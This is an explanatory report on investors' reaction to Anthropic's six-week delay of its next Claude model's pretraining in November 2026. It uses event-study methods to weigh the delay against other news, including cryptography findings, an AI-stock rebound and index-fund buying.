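# How investors reacted to Anthropic's delay of its next Claude model in November 2026

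## What Anthropic announced and why the share price was watched

Shares in Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, rose by almost 16% on 30 November 2026, the day its chief executive announced that it had delayed training its next model so that the company could work on security and safety. The closing price also reflected everything else investors had learned since the previous Friday, so the rise alone does not show that they rewarded the delay.

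The share price drew attention because of an old worry about competition in AI. A company that slows down while its rivals carry on may lose business to them, and if every company expects that loss, none will slow down, even when its own staff think it should. This worry assumes that slowing down costs a company money, and a listed company's share price is one way to check that.

A voluntary slowdown is a delay or limit that a developer imposes on its own AI work without being legally required to. A commercial penalty is the loss of share value, revenue, customers, staff or funding that a company suffers because it slowed down. The hardest part is showing that the slowdown caused the loss, since a company that slows down can then gain or lose value for unrelated reasons. Share value is only one of these measures, but it reacts fastest because traders form a view of future revenue within minutes,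 long before customers have had time to leave.

### The delay

Anthropic planned to begin pretraining its next generation of models in November 2026 but will now start in January, a delay of at least six weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay in a long essay on his website, a sequel to one in September that called on the industry to slow down.

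Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large AI model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data. The model then needs further training and testing before anyone can buy it. The delay therefore concerns a frontier model (one at least as capable as the best available at the time) that does not yet exist.

Amodei delayed the model for two reasons, alignment and the security of the model's weights. Alignment means making an AI system behave ethically and as its developers and users intend. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it.

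The planned work helps explain why Anthropic would want to do it before pretraining. According to a TechCrunch report that appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), the company will look for and fix vulnerabilities, set up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, and replace outside software with its own. It will also clean the pretraining data and the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and reward. Cleaner pretraining data can only help a run that has not yet started, and security improvements are most useful if they are in place before there is a new model to steal. Some of this work was already under way. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

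Amodei said that no accident prompted the decision, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that there had been neither a security incident nor a credible concern of one. If the delay had followed a break-in, a fall in the share price could have reflected either the break-in or the delay. Investors had only Amodei's word that nothing had gone wrong, but if they believed it, they were judging the decision itself.

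The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company has given investors little information for working out the consequences. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it had neither named the next model nor set a launch date. Work on the model has not stopped entirely. Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research and development was continuing, which would let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

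Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Six weeks could therefore use up a good part of a company's lead.

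The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a measure that gives a very different answer. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. It is so small partly because research continues while the pretraining run is on hold.

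The two assessments are compatible, since Amodei's concerns Anthropic's position against its rivals and Lifland's concerns the arrival of dangerous AI. Amodei's comparison is the relevant one for judging whether the delay carried a commercial penalty. But Lifland's figure limits how far any lesson from the share price can be generalized. Even if investors were unconcerned by a delay this small, they might still react badly to one long enough to change the course of the technology.

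### Whether Anthropic paused a release

Several reporters described the news as a pause in releasing a model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, for Fortune, opened with the release but then correctly reported that the company had pushed back training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for the trade publication CyberScoop, wrote that Anthropic was delaying the public release of its latest model by six weeks. This is wrong because the six-week delay applies to pretraining, and Anthropic had not yet begun to train the model.

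The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic did pause some releases as well. In a later passage of the essay, which Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently begun to hold back new frontier models from general release, and had postponed some launches, while it improved its misuse classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch people who try to use a model for harm. Anthropic had judged that these filters fell short of the standard that more capable models require. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

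The pause described in Eadicicco's CNN story, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), was real, but it was not the six-week delay. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) distinguished the two, as did Constantin. In the passage on releases, Amodei named no models, gave no dates and did not link the pause to the six-week delay.

Customers could still buy Anthropic's existing models. Rojas checked the company's listings on 1 December and found its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, still on offer. Both had been released on 9 November. Anthropic had not withdrawn any older models either.

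The distinction matters to investors because the two kinds of delay affect revenue at different times. Holding back a finished model reduces sales immediately, while postponing a pretraining run defers some spending and doesn't reduce sales until the model would have launched, which may be many months later. Investors who traded on the headlines alone may have priced in a different delay from the one Amodei described.

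### The other measures in the essay

Nolan reported that in recent months Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period. They came mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning (the later stage in which a model learns from rewards) and inference (the running of finished models). The company is now moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior people in charge of building its models. These transfers could cost Anthropic more than the delay itself, because a pretraining run can start in January but the transferred staff have no set date to return.

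Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research meant to improve the capabilities of later ones. The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next. A few weeks earlier METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, ABC News reported.

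Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and wrote that the period may grow longer. It is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Even so, Lifland rates it above the pretraining delay. In the AI Futures Project's model, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout a period of rapid AI progress, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These figures are also medians, and the model's uncertainty is wide. The pretraining delay, which made the headlines, may therefore have done less to slow AI progress than the 14-day period.

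Much of the essay concerns legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments by the companies
- testing and auditing by government agencies or outside organisations
- independent evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
- a means of pacing the frontier as a whole, under which the government could block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities

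Anthropic already has such evaluators on its premises, including some from METR. Amodei presents the company's measures as voluntary and unilateral first steps towards the framework. He calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and hopes that careful practice at one company will lead others to follow.

The proposals make the share price harder to interpret, because Anthropic published them in the same document as the delay. A law along these lines would also hold back Anthropic's rivals, so an investor who thought it likely might expect the company to lose less ground by delaying first. Another investor might see such a law as a threat to the growth that the whole industry depends on. A day's price movement combines these judgements, so the effect of the six-week delay can't be separated from the rest.

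### A company eleven days on the stock market

Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in New York under the ticker ANT. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had sold the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. They opened at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. The public sale raised about $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering on record. A private sale at the same price, to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, was to raise a further $26 billion.

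Constantin called Anthropic the first big "pure-play" AI stock, meaning that AI is its whole business, and expected people to watch it as a test of investors' appetite for AI. This also makes the stock more useful for studying slowdowns. If Google delayed a model by six weeks, any effect on the shares of its parent, Alphabet, would be hard to separate from the effects of its search and advertising businesses. News about Anthropic's next model, by contrast, bears on nearly everything the company sells.

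The share price is also a crude measure. The shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, which is a very short record for judging how much they move on an ordinary day. Estimates of the company's value also differed widely. In October the research firm New Constructs had said that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, about a fourteenth of its value when trading opened. When buyers and sellers disagree that much, a large price move doesn't necessarily mean they have learned something important.

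Anthropic had held itself back before. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that, according to Amodei, the company had kept its Mythos model back for four months for safety, much longer than the six-week delay announced in November. In the November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But Anthropic was a private company when it kept Mythos back, so outsiders had no daily share price from which to judge the cost. Nolan called the November announcement Anthropic's first major public decision about the release of a model since its shares began trading. Whether or not "release" is the right word, the announcement was an unusual test because a company whose only business is AI chose to slow down, without any law requiring it, while the public could buy and sell its shares.

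Amodei had reasons to announce a slowdown however the shares might react, because investors were not his only audience. The day before the listing, a group of scientists had signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and on the day of the listing more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Lotz's report for Axios first appeared at 14:07 UTC, which gave shareholders 23 minutes to take in the news before they could trade on the exchange in New York.

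## The share price before, during and after the announcement

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on Monday 30 November, up from $91.88 on the previous Friday. It was their highest close since the listing and the first above $100. Monday's rise was their second double-digit gain in two sessions, and the first came before Amodei's announcement.

Closing prices marked "about" in the table are calculated from reported percentage changes. The prices for 20 and 24 November are from the middle of the session.

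| Date | Close | Change from previous close | Other figures for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 19 Nov | $97.17 | +17.07% on the $83 offer price | Opened at $111.50, high of $115.10; Nasdaq Composite −2.3% |
| Fri 20 Nov | near $86 in late morning | about −11% at that point | |
| Mon 23 Nov | about $87.50 | −10% over two sessions | Missed a rally in other AI stocks |
| Tue 24 Nov | $82.78 in early trading | −5.4% at that point | First trades below the offer price |
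| Wed 25 Nov | about $82.79 | −5.4% over two sessions | Low of $73.85 on this day or the day before |
| Fri 27 Nov | $91.88 | +10.98% | Shortened session; Nasdaq Composite +2.31% |
| Mon 30 Nov | $106.45 | +15.86% | Nasdaq Composite +1.45% |
| Tue 1 Dec | about $110.76 | +4.05% | |
| Wed 2 Dec | $111.78 | +0.9% | Opened at $106.65; Nasdaq Composite −0.45% |
| Thu 3 Dec | about $121.04 | +8.28% | |
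| Fri 4 Dec | about $126 | +4.1% | Fell to $114.44 in early trading; Nasdaq Composite −2.37% |

### Where the closing prices come from

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to both Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reported a price of $82.78 early on 24 November, down 5.4%, which implies a close of about $87.50 the day before. The shares rose 10.98% on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). That gain took the price to $91.88, which implies a close of about $82.79 on 25 November, the last session before Thanksgiving.

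It is unclear even whether the stock rose on 25 November. *美股收评：道指日线七连涨，Anthropic再创收盘新高，英伟达跌3%*, from the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), counted 2 December as the fifth gain in a row, which would mean that it did. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) counted 3 December as the fifth, which would mean the run began only in the session after 25 November. The low of $73.85, from MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), must have come on 24 or 25 November, because the stock had not traded below $83 before then and was climbing from the start of the next session.

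The closing prices after the announcement are mostly consistent with one another. *龙头科技股涨跌互现，Anthropic收涨4.05%* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), gives a gain of 4.05% for 1 December. The resulting price of $110.76 fits the next day's rise of almost 1% to $111.78.

Anthropic's stock appears to have closed at about $121.04 on 3 December, up 8.28%, the figure given in *美股成交额前20：量子安全预警引爆网安狂欢 Anthropic股价创新高* (2026) from the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网). 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) described a price of $114.44 the next morning as a fall of 5.45%, which implies the same close. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a close of $119.68, but it was published at 1:01 pm in New York, three hours before the market closed.

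That fall came on 4 December, when the shares touched $124.17 and then dropped almost 8% by 9:47 am, 17 minutes after the opening. They seem to have recovered and closed 4.1% higher, at a record, according to *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026). This is the least reliable close in the table, because its only source is that article, which is labelled as AI-generated. The article is right about at least one other stock, Nvidia. It gives a fall of more than 7%, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported 7.81%.

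EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that the stock closed "Friday" at $91.88, up 10.98%, but those figures are for 27 November. Anyone who took them for 4 December would conclude that Anthropic had lost 24% of its value in a day.

### 30 November hour by hour

Trading began at 9:30 am New York time, shortly after the news broke. The shares opened roughly 7% higher, at about $98, according to Nolan's Fortune story on the delay. An EconoTimes headline, apparently from early afternoon, gave the gain as 11.4%, or about $102. At 3:53 pm the stock was up 17%, at roughly $107.50, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic股价尾盘涨幅扩大至17%* (2026). It slipped slightly in the last seven minutes and closed up 15.86%.

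More than half of the day's gain came after the opening. The delay fit in a headline, so traders could price it in at once, but the essay was long, and investors may have needed hours to decide what the rest of it meant for Anthropic. Other news also reached them during the day. The later part of the rise is therefore weaker evidence about the delay than the first 7%.

Even the opening jump may partly reflect other news. The market had closed at 1 pm on Friday, so Monday's first trades reflected more than 68 hours of news, and the essay had been public for only a small part of that time.

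### How many shares changed hands

정 (2026) reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, on the Korean news site inews24, that investors traded 335.5 million Anthropic shares on 30 November, 2.3 times as many as in the previous session. That implies they traded about 146 million in that session, on Friday.

The comparison exaggerates the change because trading lasted three and a half hours on Friday and six and a half on Monday. The New York exchanges close three hours early on the Friday after Thanksgiving, and *Anthropic zurück über 83 Dollar* (2026), on the German site FinanzNachrichten, confirms the shortened session. About 42 million shares traded per hour on Friday and 52 million on Monday, an increase of roughly a quarter.

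Trading was still heavy on Monday. Volume equalled 30% of the shares sold in Anthropic's public offering, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November had come to 1.127 billion, including the extra shares its banks had an option to buy. Some of Monday's volume probably came from index funds, since the index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close.

About $35 billion worth of shares changed hands on Monday. The total was $86.5 billion on the first day of trading, according to 东方财富网's *美股成交额前20：Anthropic上市首秀大涨 芯片股集体下挫* (2026). It was about $21 billion on 3 December and slightly more on 4 December.

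### Why published market values differ

정 reported that Anthropic's market capitalisation (share price multiplied by number of shares) was $1.42 trillion at Monday's close, $190 billion more than on Friday. But Nolan had put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83. Together, the two figures suggest that Anthropic lost value while its shares gained 28%.

The two values differ because they use different share counts. Dividing each value by its share price gives about 13.3 billion shares for the first and about 18 billion for the second. ABC Bourse, which reported a value of nearly $2.2 trillion on 3 December, noted that this included all potential shares, meaning those that would be created if, for example, employees exercised their stock options. On the larger count, Anthropic was worth about $1.9 trillion on 30 November, after gaining more than $260 billion that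 day. Percentage changes are the same on either count, because the number of shares cancels out.

The public offering was 1.127 billion shares, about one in twelve of the company's total. When few shares are available to buy, a given amount of demand can move the price more.

### Measuring the effect with an event study

An event study estimates how much news changed a company's value by measuring how its share price moved around the announcement.

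1. The researcher chooses an event window, usually the day of the announcement and perhaps a day or two on either side.
2. From a long period before the event, often 100 to 250 trading days, the researcher estimates how the stock normally moves with the market. This means fitting a straight line: expected return = α + β × market return. Here α is the stock's average daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market, so a stock with a β of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%.
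3. The researcher subtracts the expected return from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return, the part of the price change that the wider market does not account for.
4. The researcher compares the abnormal return with the stock's ordinary day-to-day scatter around the line. A 3% move means a lot for a stock that rarely strays by 1%, and little for one that often strays by 5%.

A simpler version skips the second step by assuming that α is zero and β is one, so that the stock would have moved with the market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose 15.86% and the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, rose 1.45%. The abnormal return was therefore about 14.4 percentage points, or roughly $177 billion based on Friday's market capitalisation of about $1.23 trillion, calculated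 with the smaller share count.

The choice of index makes little difference. The abnormal return is 15.2 points against the S&P 500, which rose 0.65%, and 13.1 points against the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which rose 2.74%. Alphabet is a poor benchmark because it owns Anthropic shares and may have risen partly because they did. Against Alphabet alone, which gained 7.4% that day, the abnormal return would be 8.5 points.

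### Why six sessions are too few

Anthropic's stock traded for six sessions before the announcement, which gives only five daily changes because the first day has no earlier market price to compare with. A straight line fitted to five points is little better than a guess, and the stock did not move consistently with the market. On 27 November it rose almost five times as much as the Nasdaq Composite, and on 4 December it apparently rose while the index fell by more than 2%.

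The uncertainty about β has only a limited effect on the estimate, because the market moved so little on 30 November. The abnormal return would be 13 points if Anthropic's true β were 2, and 9 points if it were about 4.75, as Friday's ratio suggests. On any plausible β, Anthropic's shares rose far more than the market's movement would account for.

The bigger difficulty is judging whether a rise of that size was unusual for this stock. It would normally be extraordinary for a company worth more than $1 trillion, but Anthropic's shares had swung sharply since they listed. On the first day they fell 13% in about half an hour, from $111.50 to near $97. The next day they were down 11% by late morning. Within a week of the listing they had traded 36% below their first-day high. On 27 November they rose 10.98%, which cannot have been a response to the delay unless word of it had leaked.

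The closing prices for 20 and 24 November are missing, but the known closes show that the stock's typical daily change over those five sessions was at least 6.1%. This figure is a root mean square, an average that gives large moves extra weight, and it includes the market's own movement. Monday's 15.86% move was at most 2.6 times the typical change.

Statisticians with a long price record usually treat a move of about twice the typical size as unlikely to be chance, but with only five observations the threshold rises to about 2.6 times, because the estimate of the typical size is so unreliable. Monday's rise only just reaches that threshold, and only on the most favourable assumption about the missing prices. If the stock closed on 20 November near $86, where it had been trading that morning, the typical change was at least 7.4% and Monday's rise was at most 2.2 times that.

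Adding the four sessions after the announcement could reverse that result. The typical change might then be as low as 6.4%. Monday's rise would be about 2.5 times that, above the threshold of about 2.3 for nine observations. The test is not much use when a few extra days can change its result, especially since the figure for one of those days depends on the AI-generated article.

A longer event window does not solve the problem either. From the close on 27 November to the close on 4 December, Anthropic's shares gained about 37% while the Nasdaq Composite gained 0.2%. The shares closed higher every day, with no sign of the quick reversal that often follows a temporary rush of buying. But this window includes 3 December, when the shares rose 8.28% amid news about quantum computing and encryption, so that rise would also be counted as a reaction to the delay.

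## Other news that could explain the rise

News about encryption was also circulating on 30 November, one of several developments that could have lifted Anthropic's shares regardless of what investors thought of the delay. Economists call this confounding news, and they have no statistical method for removing its effect when they are studying one company on one day. They can only ask what else should have happened if a rival explanation were right, and check whether it did.

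### The cryptography findings

On the evening of 30 November, Anthropic announced four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Its unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that, in theory, attacks the mathematics behind two American encryption standards faster than earlier methods. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the algorithm is faster only at key sizes far beyond those in use. At ordinary sizes, it is much slower than existing attacks. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan as saying that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

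Anthropic posted the announcement on X at 6:01 pm in New York, two hours after the market closed and too late to affect that day's closing price. The time comes from the post's identification number, which encodes when it was posted. Otto's article for CyberScoop, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), covered the findings at 8:29 pm.

But investors could trade on what they expected Anthropic to announce. People had been speculating online for days that AI had broken a major form of encryption. Over the weekend, Elon Musk wrote that he had heard of an AI lab with an algorithm that could break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of the internet. By Monday morning, Reuters had reported that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about post-quantum encryption (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). MarketWatch wrote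 that Monday's close came "ahead of an expected cybersecurity announcement".

The exact time of the Reuters report is uncertain. Nolan, writing an hour after the market opened, said that Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, so the report may have come after the shares' initial jump of 7%.

| New York time | News | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend | Rumours about broken encryption | $91.88 at Friday's close |
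| 9:07 am | Axios reports the delay | Main session not yet open |
| 9:30 am | Trading opens | About $98 |
| Morning, hour uncertain | Reuters reports that Anthropic is planning an announcement | Unknown |
| Early afternoon | | About $102 |
| 3:53 pm | | About $107.50 |
| 4:00 pm | Trading closes | $106.45 |
| 6:01 pm | Anthropic announces the four papers | Main session closed |

Cybersecurity shares rose sharply that day. Cloudflare gained 11.9%, Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, Zscaler 8.8% and CrowdStrike 8.3%, according to 정, who linked the gains to the encryption news. Customers who fear that their encryption is failing may spend more on protection. Box fell 5.6% and Asana 4.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St., a financial news site, so the gains were not part of a general rally in software. The encryption news was therefore probably moving prices well before Anthropic announced the papers.

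The news may not have lifted Anthropic, whose business differs from that of the security companies. Some investors might have bought its shares because a model that surprises cryptographers looks valuable, while others might have sold them because a company whose models threaten encryption is more likely to face government control. The security companies may also have gained from Amodei's essay, which described a large security effort, although part of that effort is to replace outside software with Anthropic's own.

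A second day of cryptography news helps to show whether investors reacted more strongly to that kind of news or to the delay. On 3 December investors learned that American companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Zscaler rose 14.2%, CrowdStrike 13.6% and Cloudflare 13.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks dominate December 3 session gainers, led by Zscaler's 14.2% surge* (2026). Anthropic gained 8.28% that day without announcing a new delay. EconoTimes reported another fall, like the one on 30 November, in shares linked to cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption.

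Zscaler, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare rose by an average of 9.7% on 30 November and 13.7% on 3 December. If Anthropic's response to cryptography news was in the same proportion to theirs on both days, that news would account for about 6 percentage points of its 15.86% rise on 30 November. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single comparison and assumes that nothing else moved Anthropic on 3 December, but it is still the best evidence that cryptography news could explain a substantial part of the rise.

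### A rebound that had already begun

Anthropic's shares had already gained almost 11% on 27 November, before investors knew of the delay. 정 attributes some of Monday's rise to bargain hunters, who bought because the shares had fallen below the offer price the previous week.

Bargain hunting does not fit the timing of the rise well. Friday's close of $91.88 was already 11% above the offer price, so nobody who waited until Monday could buy for less than the offer price. Some investors may have thought the shares cheap even at $92, but they could have bought on Friday too.

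A rise on one day does little to predict a rise on the next, since traders who expect prices to go up on Monday will buy before then. The rebound can explain Monday's gain only if something kept bringing in buyers. One possibility is short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. When the price rises instead, some of them have to buy quickly to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further. Whether this happened with Anthropic's stock depends on how many shares investors had sold short, which is unknown.

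Other company news may have attracted buyers. A few analysts were publishing their first ratings of the stock that week. 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of Monday's *Halftime Report*, a CNBC programme, also mentions a leaked memo about annualised revenue of nearly $1 trillion. If investors believed the figure was Anthropic's revenue, it would have mattered far more to them than a six-week delay. But the only source is one line in that summary, and the figure is so large that it is probably a mistake or a distant projection.

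Bad news about a competitor could also have contributed to the rise. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a funding round and had cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. MarketWatch mentioned this report on 1 December, but it is unclear whether investors had seen it by Monday's close. However, the Financial Times also said that Anthropic's lower-than-expected valuation had added to the pressure on OpenAI.

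Other AI companies shared much of the rebound. In the week to 2 December, Anthropic's shares gained 34%, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, gained 23% and 18%, according to *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026).

### The recovery in AI shares

In November 2026, the S&P 500 lost 3.1% and the Nasdaq Composite 3.8%, the worst November for both since the 2008 financial crisis. 정 attributes the losses to doubts about whether investment in AI would pay off, uncertainty over the management of the chipmaker Nvidia, and a possible rise in interest rates.

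Investors were more hopeful by the end of the month. Mike Wilson, a Morgan Stanley strategist who had been cautious all summer, said the correction was over and recommended buying. His podcast came out only as the market closed on 30 November, but CNBC's panel had discussed his view of chip shares earlier that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s feed.

CoreWeave rose almost 9% and Nebius almost 8% that afternoon, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026). Among chip companies, Micron closed up 6.73%, Broadcom 3.83% and Nvidia 1.37%. The recovery was much narrower in the rest of the market, where only six of the S&P 500's eleven sectors were up.

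If Anthropic was recovering along with other AI companies, a broad index is the wrong comparison. Anthropic beat the Nasdaq Composite by 14.4 percentage points, but it beat CoreWeave by only about 7. CoreWeave is in some ways the better match, because its business also depends on AI and its shares also swing widely. (24/7 Wall St. put the Nasdaq Composite's gain at 3.96%, but 정 and EconoTimes agree on 1.45%. Even with the higher figure, Anthropic's lead would be about 12 points.)

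However, Anthropic's shares had not reliably moved with those of these companies before. On 23 November, Nvidia's board approved the return of Jensen Huang as chief executive, and AI shares surged. That afternoon CoreWeave was up 21% and Oracle 12%, while Anthropic was down 4%, according to *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026). Moadel suggests that confidence in Nvidia helps CoreWeave and Oracle more directly because they sell the computing power that companies like Anthropic rent. A recovery among the suppliers would therefore not necessarily have lifted Anthropic a week later.

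The suppliers' shares may even have risen because Anthropic's did. A company with a high share price can raise money more easily, and Anthropic would spend much of that money on computing power. But delaying a pretraining run also delays some demand for computing power. If investors had expected the delay to cause a lasting cut in spending, the suppliers' shares should have fallen. They rose, so either investors did not expect a lasting cut or other news outweighed it.

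Alphabet's rise of 7.4% is harder to interpret, because Google's parent owns shares in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it. Its stake became more valuable when Anthropic's shares rose, but that can explain only a little of Alphabet's gain. Alphabet's market capitalisation first passed $3 trillion in 2025, and if it was still worth at least that much, a rise of 7.4% added more than $220 billion. Anthropic's total value rose by between $190 billion and about $260 billion, depending on the share count. A 10% stake, for example, would have gained at most $26 billion, less than 1% of Alphabet's value.

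Anthropic owns no comparable stake in Alphabet, so a rise in Alphabet's shares could have lifted Anthropic's only by making investors keener on AI companies in general. Competition doesn't explain why both rose, because an investor who expected Google to win customers if Anthropic fell behind would have sold Anthropic. Most likely, both rose with the recovery in AI stocks, and Alphabet may also have had some good news of its own. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic therefore distorts the comparison by only about a point. Anthropic gained 8.5 points more than Alphabet, close to its extra gain over CoreWeave.

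### Index funds and the supply of shares

Index funds copy a list of companies and have to buy shares in any company that joins it, whatever its prospects. On 21 December, Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow that index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

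Estimates of how much Anthropic stock these funds will need vary widely:

- about $4.6 billion, from Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*
- about $6 billion, from market estimates that Inquisitr reported
- more than $12 billion, from the bank JPMorgan, as reported by Parekh (2026), in *AI*

At Monday's closing price, these sums equal between 4% and 10% of the shares in the public offering, enough to affect the price. But Nasdaq made its announcement late on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), three days after the rise. Traders could have bought earlier in anticipation, because SpaceX had joined the index under the same fast-track rules a few months before. But they could have done so on any day since the listing, and nothing about Anthropic's chances of joining seems to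 have changed on 30 November.

Anthropic's entry into MSCI's global indexes, which was due at Monday's close, is a better candidate. Funds that track an index usually buy a company's shares as close as possible to the moment it joins, and other traders buy earlier to sell to them. If this buying had caused the rise, the price should have jumped late in the day and fallen back once the funds had finished. The price climbed during the afternoon, but it slipped in the last seven minutes and rose another 4% the next day. The MSCI purchases may have added to Monday's gain, but they are unlikely to explain much of it.

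The shortage of tradable shares affects the size of price movements more than their direction, so it would also have deepened a fall if investors had disliked the delay. The 16% rise may therefore reflect a smaller change of opinion than the same rise would at a company whose shares are easy to buy.

Lock-ups, the periods after a listing when insiders may not sell, help to limit the supply of shares. Moadel mentions 180-day restrictions at Anthropic, which would end in mid-May 2027 if counted from the offer on 18 November. Investors who expect many insiders to sell then may pay less for the shares now. But Anthropic announced no change to the lock-ups on 30 November, so they don't explain why the price rose that day.

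### The proposed federal law

The federal law that Amodei proposed in the same essay is the rival explanation hardest to separate from the delay. Some journalists gave the proposal more prominence than the delay. MarketWatch listed the regulatory framework first and the delay second when it described Monday's rise, and an EconoTimes headline that afternoon linked the gain to the "federal AI proposal". EconoTimes later added that the timing did not show that the proposal had caused the gain.

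Investors who feared strict limits on the whole industry would have sold chipmakers, computing suppliers and Google along with Anthropic, but all of these rose. So there is little sign that investors saw the proposal as an immediate threat.

The proposal probably did not add much to Anthropic's value either, because an essay by a chief executive is unlikely to make Congress pass a law. Suppose investors thought the law would make Anthropic worth 20% more by holding back its rivals, and that the essay raised the chance of its passing by five percentage points. The shares should then have risen by 1%. For the same five-point increase to explain the whole abnormal return of 14.4 points, the law would have to make the company worth almost four times as much. Investors also already knew roughly what Amodei wanted, because he had described it in his September essay.

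His support for regulation may have affected investors less directly, by making the company seem more trustworthy to governments and cautious customers. The delay could have had the same effect. If investors bought the shares because the whole essay made Anthropic look responsible, it makes little sense to divide the gain among its parts.

### How to separate the causes

Other news could explain nearly all of the rise. If Anthropic would have matched CoreWeave's 9% on a day without news of its own, and the cryptography news added another 6 points, about 1 point would be left for everything in the essay. The remainder may be larger, because both figures may include some of the same optimism about AI. It could also be negative, which would mean that the delay lowered Anthropic's value and other news more than offset the loss.

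Minute-by-minute prices from overnight and early-morning trading would narrow the range, because they would show how far Anthropic's shares had moved before Axios reported the delay at 9:07 am. A rise before then would suggest that the encryption rumours or the general recovery was responsible, while a jump in the next few minutes would suggest it was the essay. Trading is light at those hours, so a few large orders could distort the result.

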